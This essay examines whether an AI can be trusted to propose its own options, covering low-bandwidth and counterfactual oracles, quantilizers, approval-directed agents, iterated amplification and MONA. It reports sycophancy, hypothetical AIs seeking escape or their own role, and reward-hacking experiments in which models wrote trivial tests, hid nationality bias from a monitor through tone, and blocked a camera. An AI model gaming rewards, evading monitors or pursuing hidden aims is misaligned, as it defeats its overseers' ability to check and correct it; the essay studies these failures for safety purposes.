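# Can an AI be trusted to propose its own options, rather than choose among options people give it?

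## What changes when the AI writes the options

People who want an AI system's help with a decision can write the options themselves and ask the system to choose, or they can ask it what the options are. A *given list* is a set of options that people wrote before they asked the AI anything, and the AI may only choose from that set. A *proposal* is an answer, plan or option that the AI composes itself. The *judge* is whoever decides whether to accept a proposal, usually a person but sometimes a weaker AI. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

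Suppose a city's river floods, and its engineers list four measures: raise the levee, dig a basin to hold storm water, enlarge the drains, or buy and demolish the houses nearest the river. The council gives an AI this list, along with maps and a budget, and asks which measure is best. At worst, the AI will pick the weakest of four measures that the engineers already thought worth listing. If the council instead leaves out the list and asks, "What are our options?", the AI may suggest an idea the engineers never had, such as paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood. It may also omit one of the engineers' measures, and the AI chooses the wording of every option.

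### Honesty, safety and completeness

The council wants honest proposals, safe proposals and a complete answer from that page, and it can get any of these without the others. An honest proposal states what the AI's own information supports about the option, including any drawbacks that information shows. A safe proposal would not cause serious harm if the city adopted it. A complete answer contains the options and drawbacks the council would want to hear about.

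An AI's proposal can be honest but unsafe if the AI recommends a wider river channel and discloses all the information it has, but the faster water then floods the next town downstream. If the AI recommends the basin, which is a sound idea, but withholds its own estimate that upkeep will cost twice the budget, the proposal is safe but dishonest. The AI can also describe five harmless measures accurately but omit buying out the houses, which would have done the most good in this city.

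An *omission* is an option or drawback that the AI knows about and leaves out, even though the judge would want to hear it. If the AI has no information about buy-outs, the page is incomplete but contains no omission in this sense. The council cannot tell from reading the page whether the AI knew about buy-outs.

When people write the list of options, they can check in advance every answer the AI could give, though the list may still be incomplete because engineers forget things too.

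### Three bits against 7,800

That advantage is easy to calculate. A message of *n* bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ possibilities, so a choice among four options carries 2 bits and a choice among eight carries 3. Engineers can read all eight, estimate what each would cost, and remove the dangerous ones before the AI sees the list.

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens picks each token from 50,000 candidates, so each token can carry up to log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. An answer of 500 tokens, roughly a page, can therefore carry up to about 7,800 bits. The real figure is lower because most strings of tokens are gibberish. But even if sensible prose carried only one bit per token, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰ possible pages, more than a 1 followed by 150 zeros, which is too many for anyone to vet in advance. By contrast, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) works through an example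 in which designers trust no message longer than 5 bits, which leaves room for 32 answers.

Bits measure how much choice the AI has, but they are only a loose guide to danger, because most possible pages are harmless and a single wrong "yes" can do damage. The practical difference is when the options get checked. People can finish checking a list before they give it to the AI, but when the AI writes a proposal, the judge must do all the checking after the page arrives.

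### Why an open-ended answer is harder to judge

An *open-ended output* is a free-form answer, with no fixed set of possible answers. Nobody can write an answer key for it because, as Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, such a task has too many correct responses to list. She adds that fluent answers are slow to check, because a reader can reject a gibberish summary of a book at once but may have to read the book to find the fault in a coherent one.

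Often the judge also has no other answer to compare with the proposal. Huyen notes that people who cannot score a song can still say which of two songs they prefer, and that the same holds for many AI outputs. The council has only one proposal. It could ask for several, but recent evidence suggests that this helps less than one would hope. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed human raters up to three candidate answers from an AI, in random order, each with a short rationale. When the AI's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate found the right one on a dataset about deceptive AI behaviour, and 16% on a dataset about values. Both figures are worse than picking at random. Across all eight datasets, on questions the AI got wrong, committees of three raters were right 36.7% of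 the time without the candidates and 20.6% of the time with them. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the candidates may not account for the whole drop. The figures are still evidence against the idea that seeing several AI-written options protects a judge from the AI's mistakes.

The faults can also be of kinds that nobody thought to look for. Engineers vetting a levee know what to ask about levees, but a novel measure may fail because of land law or the behaviour of the town downstream, which their checklist doesn't cover. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes such a case in flood engineering, the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam, which a congressional committee blamed on engineers who were certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction. The paper reports that about 1 new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir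 first filled, and that engineers typically did not calculate the chance of this.

### What the page leaves out

Omissions are the hardest fault to find because they give the reader nothing to question. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people notice them. College students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every hundred failures came from each branch, including a last branch for "all other problems". Some students saw a version with three of the six main branches removed. Students with the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "other". In one of the pruned versions, that share should have risen sixfold, to 46.8%, to cover the missing causes. It only doubled, and the students raised their estimates for the branches they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

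A council reading a list of five flood measures is in much the same position, and its members' memories may not help. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study by Kates, which found that people on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. If the list has no measure for a larger flood, a council member who thinks this way has little reason to notice the omission.

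A second AI could do the checking, but language models have so far been worse at finding what is missing than at finding what is wrong. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best of 14 models averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were right. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested scored between 86% and over 99%. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better on such a mechanical task.

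The weakness has since turned up in more realistic work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to compare doctors' consultations with notes that an AI might write about them. Given a flawed note and a correct version, the judges scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it lacked a fact, where 50% is chance. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, so the finding suits its business, though the team has released the benchmark. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and found that AI reviewers caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In a working deployment they studied, omissions outnumbered other errors in AI-written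 answer keys by about ten to one. Both papers count anything absent as an omission, whether or not the AI knew it.

Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on models that answered at once. The shortfall in list-writing nearly vanished when a model could reason first and a compact rule defined the list, as with "words that contain a double letter", but no such rule defines the ways to reduce flooding. Fox and colleagues improved detection of omissions somewhat by having the AI list every fact in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. Their better method still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it took the facts from a transcript, while a city has no comparable record of all its possible flood measures.

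Unlike the machines, people may notice omissions as readily as other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught other planted errors. Reviewers who know what a medical note should contain have something to compare it with, but a council facing an open question mostly does not.

### Three ways to get a bad proposal

Suppose the page leaves out buy-outs and puts the levee first, and the levee is a mistake. The AI may have poor information about this river. It could also have an aim of its own that the page serves. For instance, if training had left it with a tendency to preserve its own role, it might favour movable flood gates that need an AI to run them. Or it may have learned to please the people who rated its answers, who disliked being told that residents would lose their homes.

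The remedies differ by cause. Better data cures ignorance but not a hidden aim, which it might even help the AI pursue. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define *sycophancy* as agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled. They distinguish it from failures of competence, which occur whether or not the user signals anything. This distinction suggests a test. The council could ask its question twice and mention only once that the mayor likes levees. If the AI lists the levee first only in that version, it is pleasing the mayor. If it lists the levee first both times, ignorance and a hidden aim both remain possible, and the test cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and O'Rourke build their analysis on the hidden aim. As a deliberate worst case, they assume an AI of unlimited intelligence that wants to escape control, and at least one answer that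 would let it.

### How training on approval works

The tendency to please has a well-understood source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Training samples far more answers than people could rate as it runs, so, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, developers train a second model to imitate the ratings. This *reward model* gives every answer a score, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training, or selection among finished drafts, pushes outputs towards whatever the judge scores highly. The pressure acts on the score alone, so anything that raises the score becomes more common, including flattery and the silence about lost homes. Shapira and colleagues write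 the ideal result of such training as

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

where π₀ is the probability that the model gave answer y to prompt x beforehand, r is the score and β is the pressure. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β grows the top-scoring answers crowd out the rest. They prove that pressure amplifies a bias in the ratings but does not create one.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example of how a fairly good score can still mislead. A model gives one of three answers. Two are common, each with probability 0.49. One of these has a true quality of 0.9 and scores 0.62, and the other has a quality of 0.6 and scores 0.48. The third answer has probability 0.02 and a quality of 0.4, but it scores 0.64 because the scoring wrongly rewards one of its features. If the model writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score,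 the average score rises with the number of drafts, but average quality rises and then falls. It is 0.74 with one draft and 0.84 with four, because selection usually removes the mediocre answer. With 35 drafts, the rare bad answer is chosen more than half the time and average quality drops to 0.65. With 100 drafts, it is 0.47.

Gao and colleagues found this rise and fall in experiments with language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between score and quality grew predictably as optimisation became stronger. Gao and colleagues measured quality with another, "gold" reward model, so the curve shows what happens when one scorer imitates another imperfectly, not how soon quality would start to fall with human judges.

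OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, whose training had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thought the ratings, combined with other changes, had probably amplified the shift. Users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. Users' approval was a poor guide to the model's behaviour, and a city council that rated an AI's flood plans by how agreeable they were to read would give it the same kind of feedback.

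*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help a judge supervise an AI on work the judge could not check unaided. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest checking very many outputs.

### Four views

Those who trust the AI least would let it choose only from a list that people wrote, as some designs for "oracles" (AIs that only answer questions) require. Others would let it propose any option, as long as people approve each step before anyone carries it out. Supporters of debate would have a second AI argue against every proposal before a judge decides. Some researchers expect all these checks to fail on work like AI safety research, where human judgement can be systematically wrong, and conclude that developers must make the proposing AI trustworthy.

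## The view that an AI should only choose from a list people wrote

Restricting an AI to a list suits people who doubt both the AI's aims and their own ability to notice deception. Once they have vetted the list and would accept any item on it, they don't need to know why the AI picked the one it did. The AI can't add an item, whether it is ignorant, has a hidden aim or was trained to please.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

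Armstrong and O'Rourke turn this idea into a design called the low-bandwidth oracle. Their AI always gives whichever answer brings it the most reward. They assume the worst case, in which escaping brings the most reward, so an AI that could write any message would send one that frees it.

The designers first write a list of permitted answers, leaving out any that could lead to escape. The shortest such list is "yes" and "no". For more general answers, they can estimate how long a message must be to do harm and permit only shorter messages. They then ask one question, and the AI picks an answer from the list. People act on the answer and watch what happens. The designers set the reward by how well the answer turned out, which ends the *episode*. The AI must care only about the reward it earns within the episode.

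In one of their examples, the list names companies, and the AI has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is

R = (N − r) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's place in the week's ranking. With five companies, the best pick earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

The AI gains nothing from manipulation under these rules. It cannot send the message that would free it, because that message is not on the list, and deliberately choosing a bad option lowers its reward. Giving an odd answer now to set up a later one does not help either, because the episode ends before the later answer.

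The AI can still affect the outcome. Investors who trust it may buy the shares it names and push up the price, making its answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the AI responds. "Which of four districts will get the most rain next week?" meets that condition because a forecast doesn't affect rainfall.

Some choices have no natural score. If people fund only the research project that the AI picks, for example, they never see how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the AI by how much better its pick does. In *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, Armstrong (2019) imagines applying this method to a million AI safety projects. Picking one of a million takes about 20 bits, far more than the 5 bits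 he and O'Rourke treat as safe in their worked example. A list that long is safe only if people have vetted the projects themselves, because keeping the AI's messages short would not be enough.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, lets the AI give answers of any length but rewards it only when nobody reads the answer. An answer can manipulate people only if they read it, and the AI gets no reward when they do, so it has no incentive to manipulate them.

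After the AI answers, a random device decides whether to hide the answer, which it does only rarely. Usually it does not. In that case the AI gets a reward of zero, the episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. When the device does hide the answer, an automated system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the prediction. The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the AI's answer and S is a score such as −(F − o)². This kind of score favours an honest estimate. If the AI thinks a river is equally likely to peak at 3 metres or 5 metres, answering "4" costs it 1 point for certain, while answering "5" costs 2 points on average. Since only hidden answers count, the best policy is to predict what will happen if nobody hears the prediction.

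To illustrate this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. Over training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions.

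That is the right world for a warning to describe. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-negating prophecies, predictions that fail because people act on them. A good flood warning leads people to move their belongings upstairs, which prevents the damage it forecast. An oracle rewarded for predicting what actually happens might instead word the warning so that the damage occurs.

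The design works only for questions that people can specify so exactly that a machine can score the answer later. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the device hides the answer. Answers to "What are our options?" can't be scored this way. One entrant in Armstrong's contest suggested getting around this by having the oracle predict the most popular future posts on a research forum and scoring it by how closely its text resembled the real ones. That would yield new ideas of the kind people write anyway, though another commenter asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of the posts.

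People must also not ask the question again after an erasure, because the second answer would then shape the world that the first one predicts. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes say they think operators would probably ask again, perhaps in different words. They also describe two companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but accounts for the other's published forecast, so together they can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

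### Why a wider search can end worse

Armstrong has another argument for keeping the choice small. Suppose a hostile AI designs future worlds and shows them to people, who approve one. The AI cannot lie about how to bring about a world, so it does harm by choosing which worlds to show. It would design a *siren world*, which passes every check the inspectors think of but hides terrible suffering where they don't look. Any inspection is far simpler than a world, so the AI has many places to hide the suffering.

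The same problem can arise without a hostile AI. If such worlds are possible, a large enough search will find them by chance, and ranking the results by how good they look will put them at the top. Armstrong adds the *marketing world*, which contains no hidden malice, but where everything is arranged to impress the inspectors, even where that makes it worse to live in.

His example assumes that one candidate in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable, one in 10¹²⁰ is a trap, and every trap looks better than every acceptable candidate. A random search of 10¹¹⁰ candidates should find about 10¹⁰ acceptable ones and has about a one in ten billion chance of finding a trap, so the best-looking candidate is almost certainly acceptable. A search of 10¹³⁰ candidates should find about 10¹⁰ traps, and one of them will look best, even though acceptable candidates still outnumber traps by 10²⁰ to one.

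The harm comes from choosing the best-looking candidate, and a wider search increases it. If people took the first candidate that passed inspection, their chance of a trap would stay near 1 in 10²⁰ however long they searched. The argument also depends on looks and quality conflicting among the best-looking candidates. A critic objected that if the two were unrelated among acceptable candidates, choosing the best-looking one would be no worse than choosing at random. Nobody has measured how common traps are, so the numbers are illustrations of the argument, not estimates of the danger.

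Lists that people write keep the search small. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions allow 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.6 million, far too few to include a one-in-10¹²⁰ accident. The combinations may well include a good one, because people chose decisions that matter. This protection disappears if an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors helps write the list.

### Quantilizers

Another way to limit the search is to keep the AI from always picking the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an AI, called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few percent.

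Suppose engineers are equally likely to draw up any of 1,000 flood plans, and the only disastrous plan scores best. An AI that maximises the score always picks the disaster. A quantilizer that draws at random from the top 10% picks it one time in 100, and the engineers themselves would pick it one time in 1,000. The quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the engineers to pick any given plan, so the expected harm is at most ten times what the engineers would cause. For a quantilizer that draws from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

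A similar limit applies to a written list. If harm is never less than zero, the worst of N items does at most N times the average harm of the list. An AI that always picks the worst of four flood measures therefore does at most four times the expected harm of picking one at random. Quantilizing and choosing from a list are closely related in general. If people number random draws from the engineers' plans, roughly one draw in 1,000 falls in the top thousandth, so a number of about ten bits is enough to identify one. A quantilizer drawing from the top thousandth therefore does about as well as a maximiser that can send only ten bits.

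The guarantee is only as good as the starting distribution. A tenfold increase in harm may be tolerable if the original harm is small, but may not be if the distribution reflects what a reckless engineer would do. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. They also give little protection if every high-scoring plan is harmful, since they choose at random from those plans.

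### People supply the hypotheses

Some researchers would let people think of the options and have the AI supply evidence about them. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) calls this arrangement *evaluative AI* and introduces it through two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which they preferred, only three chose Bluster, though this doesn't show that people make better decisions with Prudence.

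Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then check the other diagnoses in the same way. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best.

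In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The researchers scored people's stated confidence with the Brier score, where 0 is perfect.

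| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence only, prediction hidden | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

Showing people evidence on every option worked best overall and took no longer. But the researchers had chosen houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any method that makes people rely on the AI less. If the same rates held elsewhere, people would get more answers right with the plain prediction than with evidence on every option once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. This would be true even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then found the right answer.

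The evidence could also mislead. In a follow-up with 95 people who explained their choices, the evidence for one house was wholly in favour of a medium price and strongly against a high one. The true price was high, but Le and colleagues report that all the participants chose medium. That evidence came from a statistical model with three fixed options, which was not designed to mislead. An AI with its own aim could choose which evidence to show, so if a council writes its own list but reads the AI's free-form comments on each item, the AI's open-ended output can still influence the decision.

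Evaluative AI also sometimes lets the AI add options to the list. Miller allows the AI to suggest options that people missed, and *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a version in which the AI retrieves candidate hypotheses while people add their own and remove those that look irrelevant. People still control which options they examine, but they lose the protection of having written them all.

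### Rules for what the AI may propose

People can also write rules for acceptable proposals and let the AI find options that fit. Economists have studied this arrangement between regulators and firms, and between chief executives and their managers. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Mark Armstrong and John Vickers, 2008) describes a principal who sets the rules and an agent with different preferences who picks a project. The principal can check the chosen project but does not know what else was available.

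Suppose the city is the principal and the AI is the agent, and the AI favours projects that give it a role. It knows of three projects. Movable flood gates are worth 10 to the AI and 2 to the city, a storm basin is worth 6 and 7, and paying farmers to let their fields flood is worth 3 and 9. The city announces the minimum a project must be worth to it, and the AI proposes the permitted project it values most.

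| City's minimum | AI proposes | City gets | City gets if the fields are not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gates | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Basin | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | Fields | 9 | 0 |

With a minimum of 0, the city accepts any project that does it some good and ends up with the one that does the least. A minimum of 5 rules out the gates, even though they would be better than nothing, and the AI turns to the basin. Raising the minimum to 8 gains the city another 2 points if the fields are available. If they aren't, the city rules out every project and loses the 7 points the basin would have given it. The higher minimum makes sense only if the city thinks the chance that the fields are available is above 7 in 9, or about 78%.

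Armstrong and Vickers prove that the principal should bar some projects that would benefit it whenever the agent may have more than one to choose from. Raising the minimum benefit it requires slightly above zero excludes only projects worth almost nothing to the principal, and sometimes pushes the agent towards one worth much more. If the principal gives no weight to the agent's interests, the best minimum rises with the agent's benefit, so the city should ask more of a project the more the AI stands to gain from it. Under some technical conditions, the principal should also permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from, which suggests stricter rules for an AI that can think of more plans.

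If finding projects takes effort, a principal may do better to permit some projects that harm it slightly, because an agent with little to gain would not search. In the version they published in 2010, Armstrong and Vickers also consider paying the agent to choose a desirable project.

The hardest assumption to apply to AI is that the principal can check the value of whatever the agent proposes. If a city cannot tell a project worth 2 from one worth 7, it cannot enforce a minimum of 5, and the AI can describe the gates as though they met it. With a written list, people can check the options before they hear from the AI. With rules, they have to check after the AI makes its proposal, though the rules at least settle in advance what they have to check.

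### What a list cannot prevent

The most obvious objection to restricting the AI to a list is that the list may contain no good option. People who could already name the answer need less help, and on an unsolved research problem every item may be wrong. Adding "none of these" lets the AI report that the list is bad, but not what is missing from it. Supporters can reply that a missed opportunity is usually easier to survive than a disaster. This reply is persuasive for a city with competent engineers, but much less so for a patient whose illness is on nobody's list. *Contest* concedes this drawback and adds that people cannot hold long discussions with these oracles to clarify what they mean.

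People who vet every item on a list have also not necessarily vetted every combination, since eight successive choices among four items produce 65,536 possible plans. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, designers split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles that send 5 bits each. If people cannot check the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question, which rules out questions whose parts make sense only together.

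That remedy still depends on an AI that cares only about the current episode. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, where Armstrong announced the two designs, a commenter objected that this assumes the AI will cooperate. Armstrong replied that the designers write the reward, so they can define it to end with the episode and train the AI on that reward. But even with the reward limited in this way, training might still produce an AI with longer-term aims. Rubi and Johannes think many training methods may well produce an AI that considers each prediction in isolation, but they know of no way to make that more likely.

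Finally, the AI can choose the worst item on the list. A commenter on *Contest* describes an oracle choosing among several courses of action, one of which would stop a dangerous AI that is about to emerge. If the dangerous AI would give the oracle the highest possible reward after winning, the oracle will steer people away from the course that would stop it. Every item might look harmless, because the danger comes from events that the people who wrote the list knew nothing about.

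The random second project offers some protection here, because people can stop asking the AI if its picks do no better than random ones. But this comparison takes many rounds, and a city that builds one levee will not learn how the other three measures would have done.

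## The view that an AI may propose as long as people approve each step

A written list keeps out dangerous options, but also every good option its writers missed. Other researchers would let the AI propose anything and give people a veto over each step. The AI may then suggest paying the farmers upstream, but it can't send a farmer an offer until the council approves it. The designs differ mainly in what people base their approval on and how much help they get.

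### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave an early version of this idea. In *Approval directed agents*, published on Arbital, he imagines an overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed AI would instead take the action it expects to lead to the best outcome.

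Even in chess, Arthur can act differently from a goal-directed AI. It plays the moves Hugh would think are good rather than the moves that win, so it may lose games it could have won. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both itself and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits how good its decisions can be.

Hugh still gains from this, because he doesn't have to rate most actions himself. Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Hugh can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play to examine next, and billions of sensible small decisions could add up to better chess than Hugh plays.

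Christiano expects mistakes in this design to be mild. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, then Arthur, the AI, does careless work, and Hugh notices. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error, because Hugh would correct it.

Hugh does have to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best given the facts and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 to crossing when the bridge collapses and 0.9 to an unnecessary detour, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur takes the detour.

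To Christiano, the most important question is whether anyone can build an intelligent AI of this kind without goal-directed behaviour inside it. Predicting ratings well may require planning, which may introduce goals. He suggests that Hugh's approval could also govern Arthur's inner decisions, down to which calculation to run. An AI built that way would not look for actions that Hugh overrates, because Hugh wouldn't approve of its doing so. Christiano concedes that developers could not control how the AI makes its inner decisions if they found it by a blind search, testing many candidates and keeping whichever behaved best. A candidate that earned approval in the tests might not seek it elsewhere. He thought such a search unlikely, but training a large language model on ratings is similar enough to make his concession important.

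### Splitting the judgement into smaller questions

If the overseer limits the AI, an obvious remedy is to improve the overseer. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI answer those, and the person combines the answers.

Suppose the council wants to know whether flooding the farmers' fields would keep the next big flood out of the city. Its engineer asks the AI how much water the fields would have to hold. The AI answers that the river's flow will exceed the channel's capacity by 50 cubic metres a second for six hours, which makes 50 × 6 × 3,600 = 1,080,000 cubic metres. She then asks how much the fields can hold, and it answers that 200 hectares, flooded to an average depth of half a metre, hold 1,000,000 cubic metres.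 She concludes that the plan falls 80,000 cubic metres short and that another 16 hectares would hold the rest. She can check the flow against gauge records and the area against a map. If she doubts the figure for depth, she can split that question again and ask about each field.

The training turns this teamwork into a skill of the AI's own:

1. A person, H, answers questions with the help of several copies of the AI, X, and the developers record how H splits each question and combines the answers.
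2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H's part, so that H does not have to do it every time.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions together.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without any splitting.

At first X answers at random and H does all the work. X then learns to answer the easiest questions, which lets H handle slightly harder ones, and X learns to answer those in turn. If each question splits into four, five levels of splitting produce 4⁵ = 1,024 small questions. If all goes well, X eventually answers the top question about as well as a large team that had worked through all of them. X has no outside score for its answers, so its standard comes entirely from how H combines the answers to the smaller questions.

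Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computing power per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of questions being split, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program replaced the person, and they say the results provide no evidence on whether people can split real questions.

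The flood example shows how a split can go wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but the plan fails if the rising river fills the fields before the peak arrives. The engineer did not ask about timing, and neither answer she received would alert her to it.

### MONA

The next design changes what the AI learns from. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The method aims to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps, at least two of which are useless alone but raise the reward together.

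Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such sequences because it gives each action credit for everything that follows. The training maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA maximises only

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

where rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and rᵢᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The optimisation is short-sighted because credit stops at the end of the step, while the overseer supplies the foresight. The estimate must not depend on what actually happened afterwards.

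Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives the AI an incentive to control every later state and reward, and that MONA limits that incentive to the current step. The AI can still gain by fooling the overseer about that step.

They built three settings that each included a hack, and compared the methods in them. In each setting, both versions of the AI received the same feedback and differed only in how credit passed from later steps to earlier ones.

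In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher scores than MONA on the model's own tests, but lower scores on good tests the researchers had held back. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, and they think this instruction affected the learning in subtle ways.

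In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers rewarded the model for accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones, and arranged the data so that the applicant's finances pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

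The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 and almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, and then to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference. A council reading a page of flood options could be swayed by tone in the same way, even if every figure were accurate.

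The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, after which the camera would end the episode. Each box pushed in earned 1 point, so an agent could earn 2 points by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both in. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the final rates from the original team's released data, and also replaced the exact approval with models that had learned to predict it. Heath is an independent researcher, and the study has not been peer reviewed.

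| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval came from a calculation of the ideal behaviour. No city council will have such a calculation for its flood defences, so the last row is closer to real use. But that row is weak evidence, because the run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original, and the agent mostly failed to learn the task. A longer run might produce a competent agent or a hacking one.

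In a fourth setting, a series of auctions, Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach bidders to collude. The bidders tried collusion but then abandoned it, so the researchers could not test whether MONA would prevent it.

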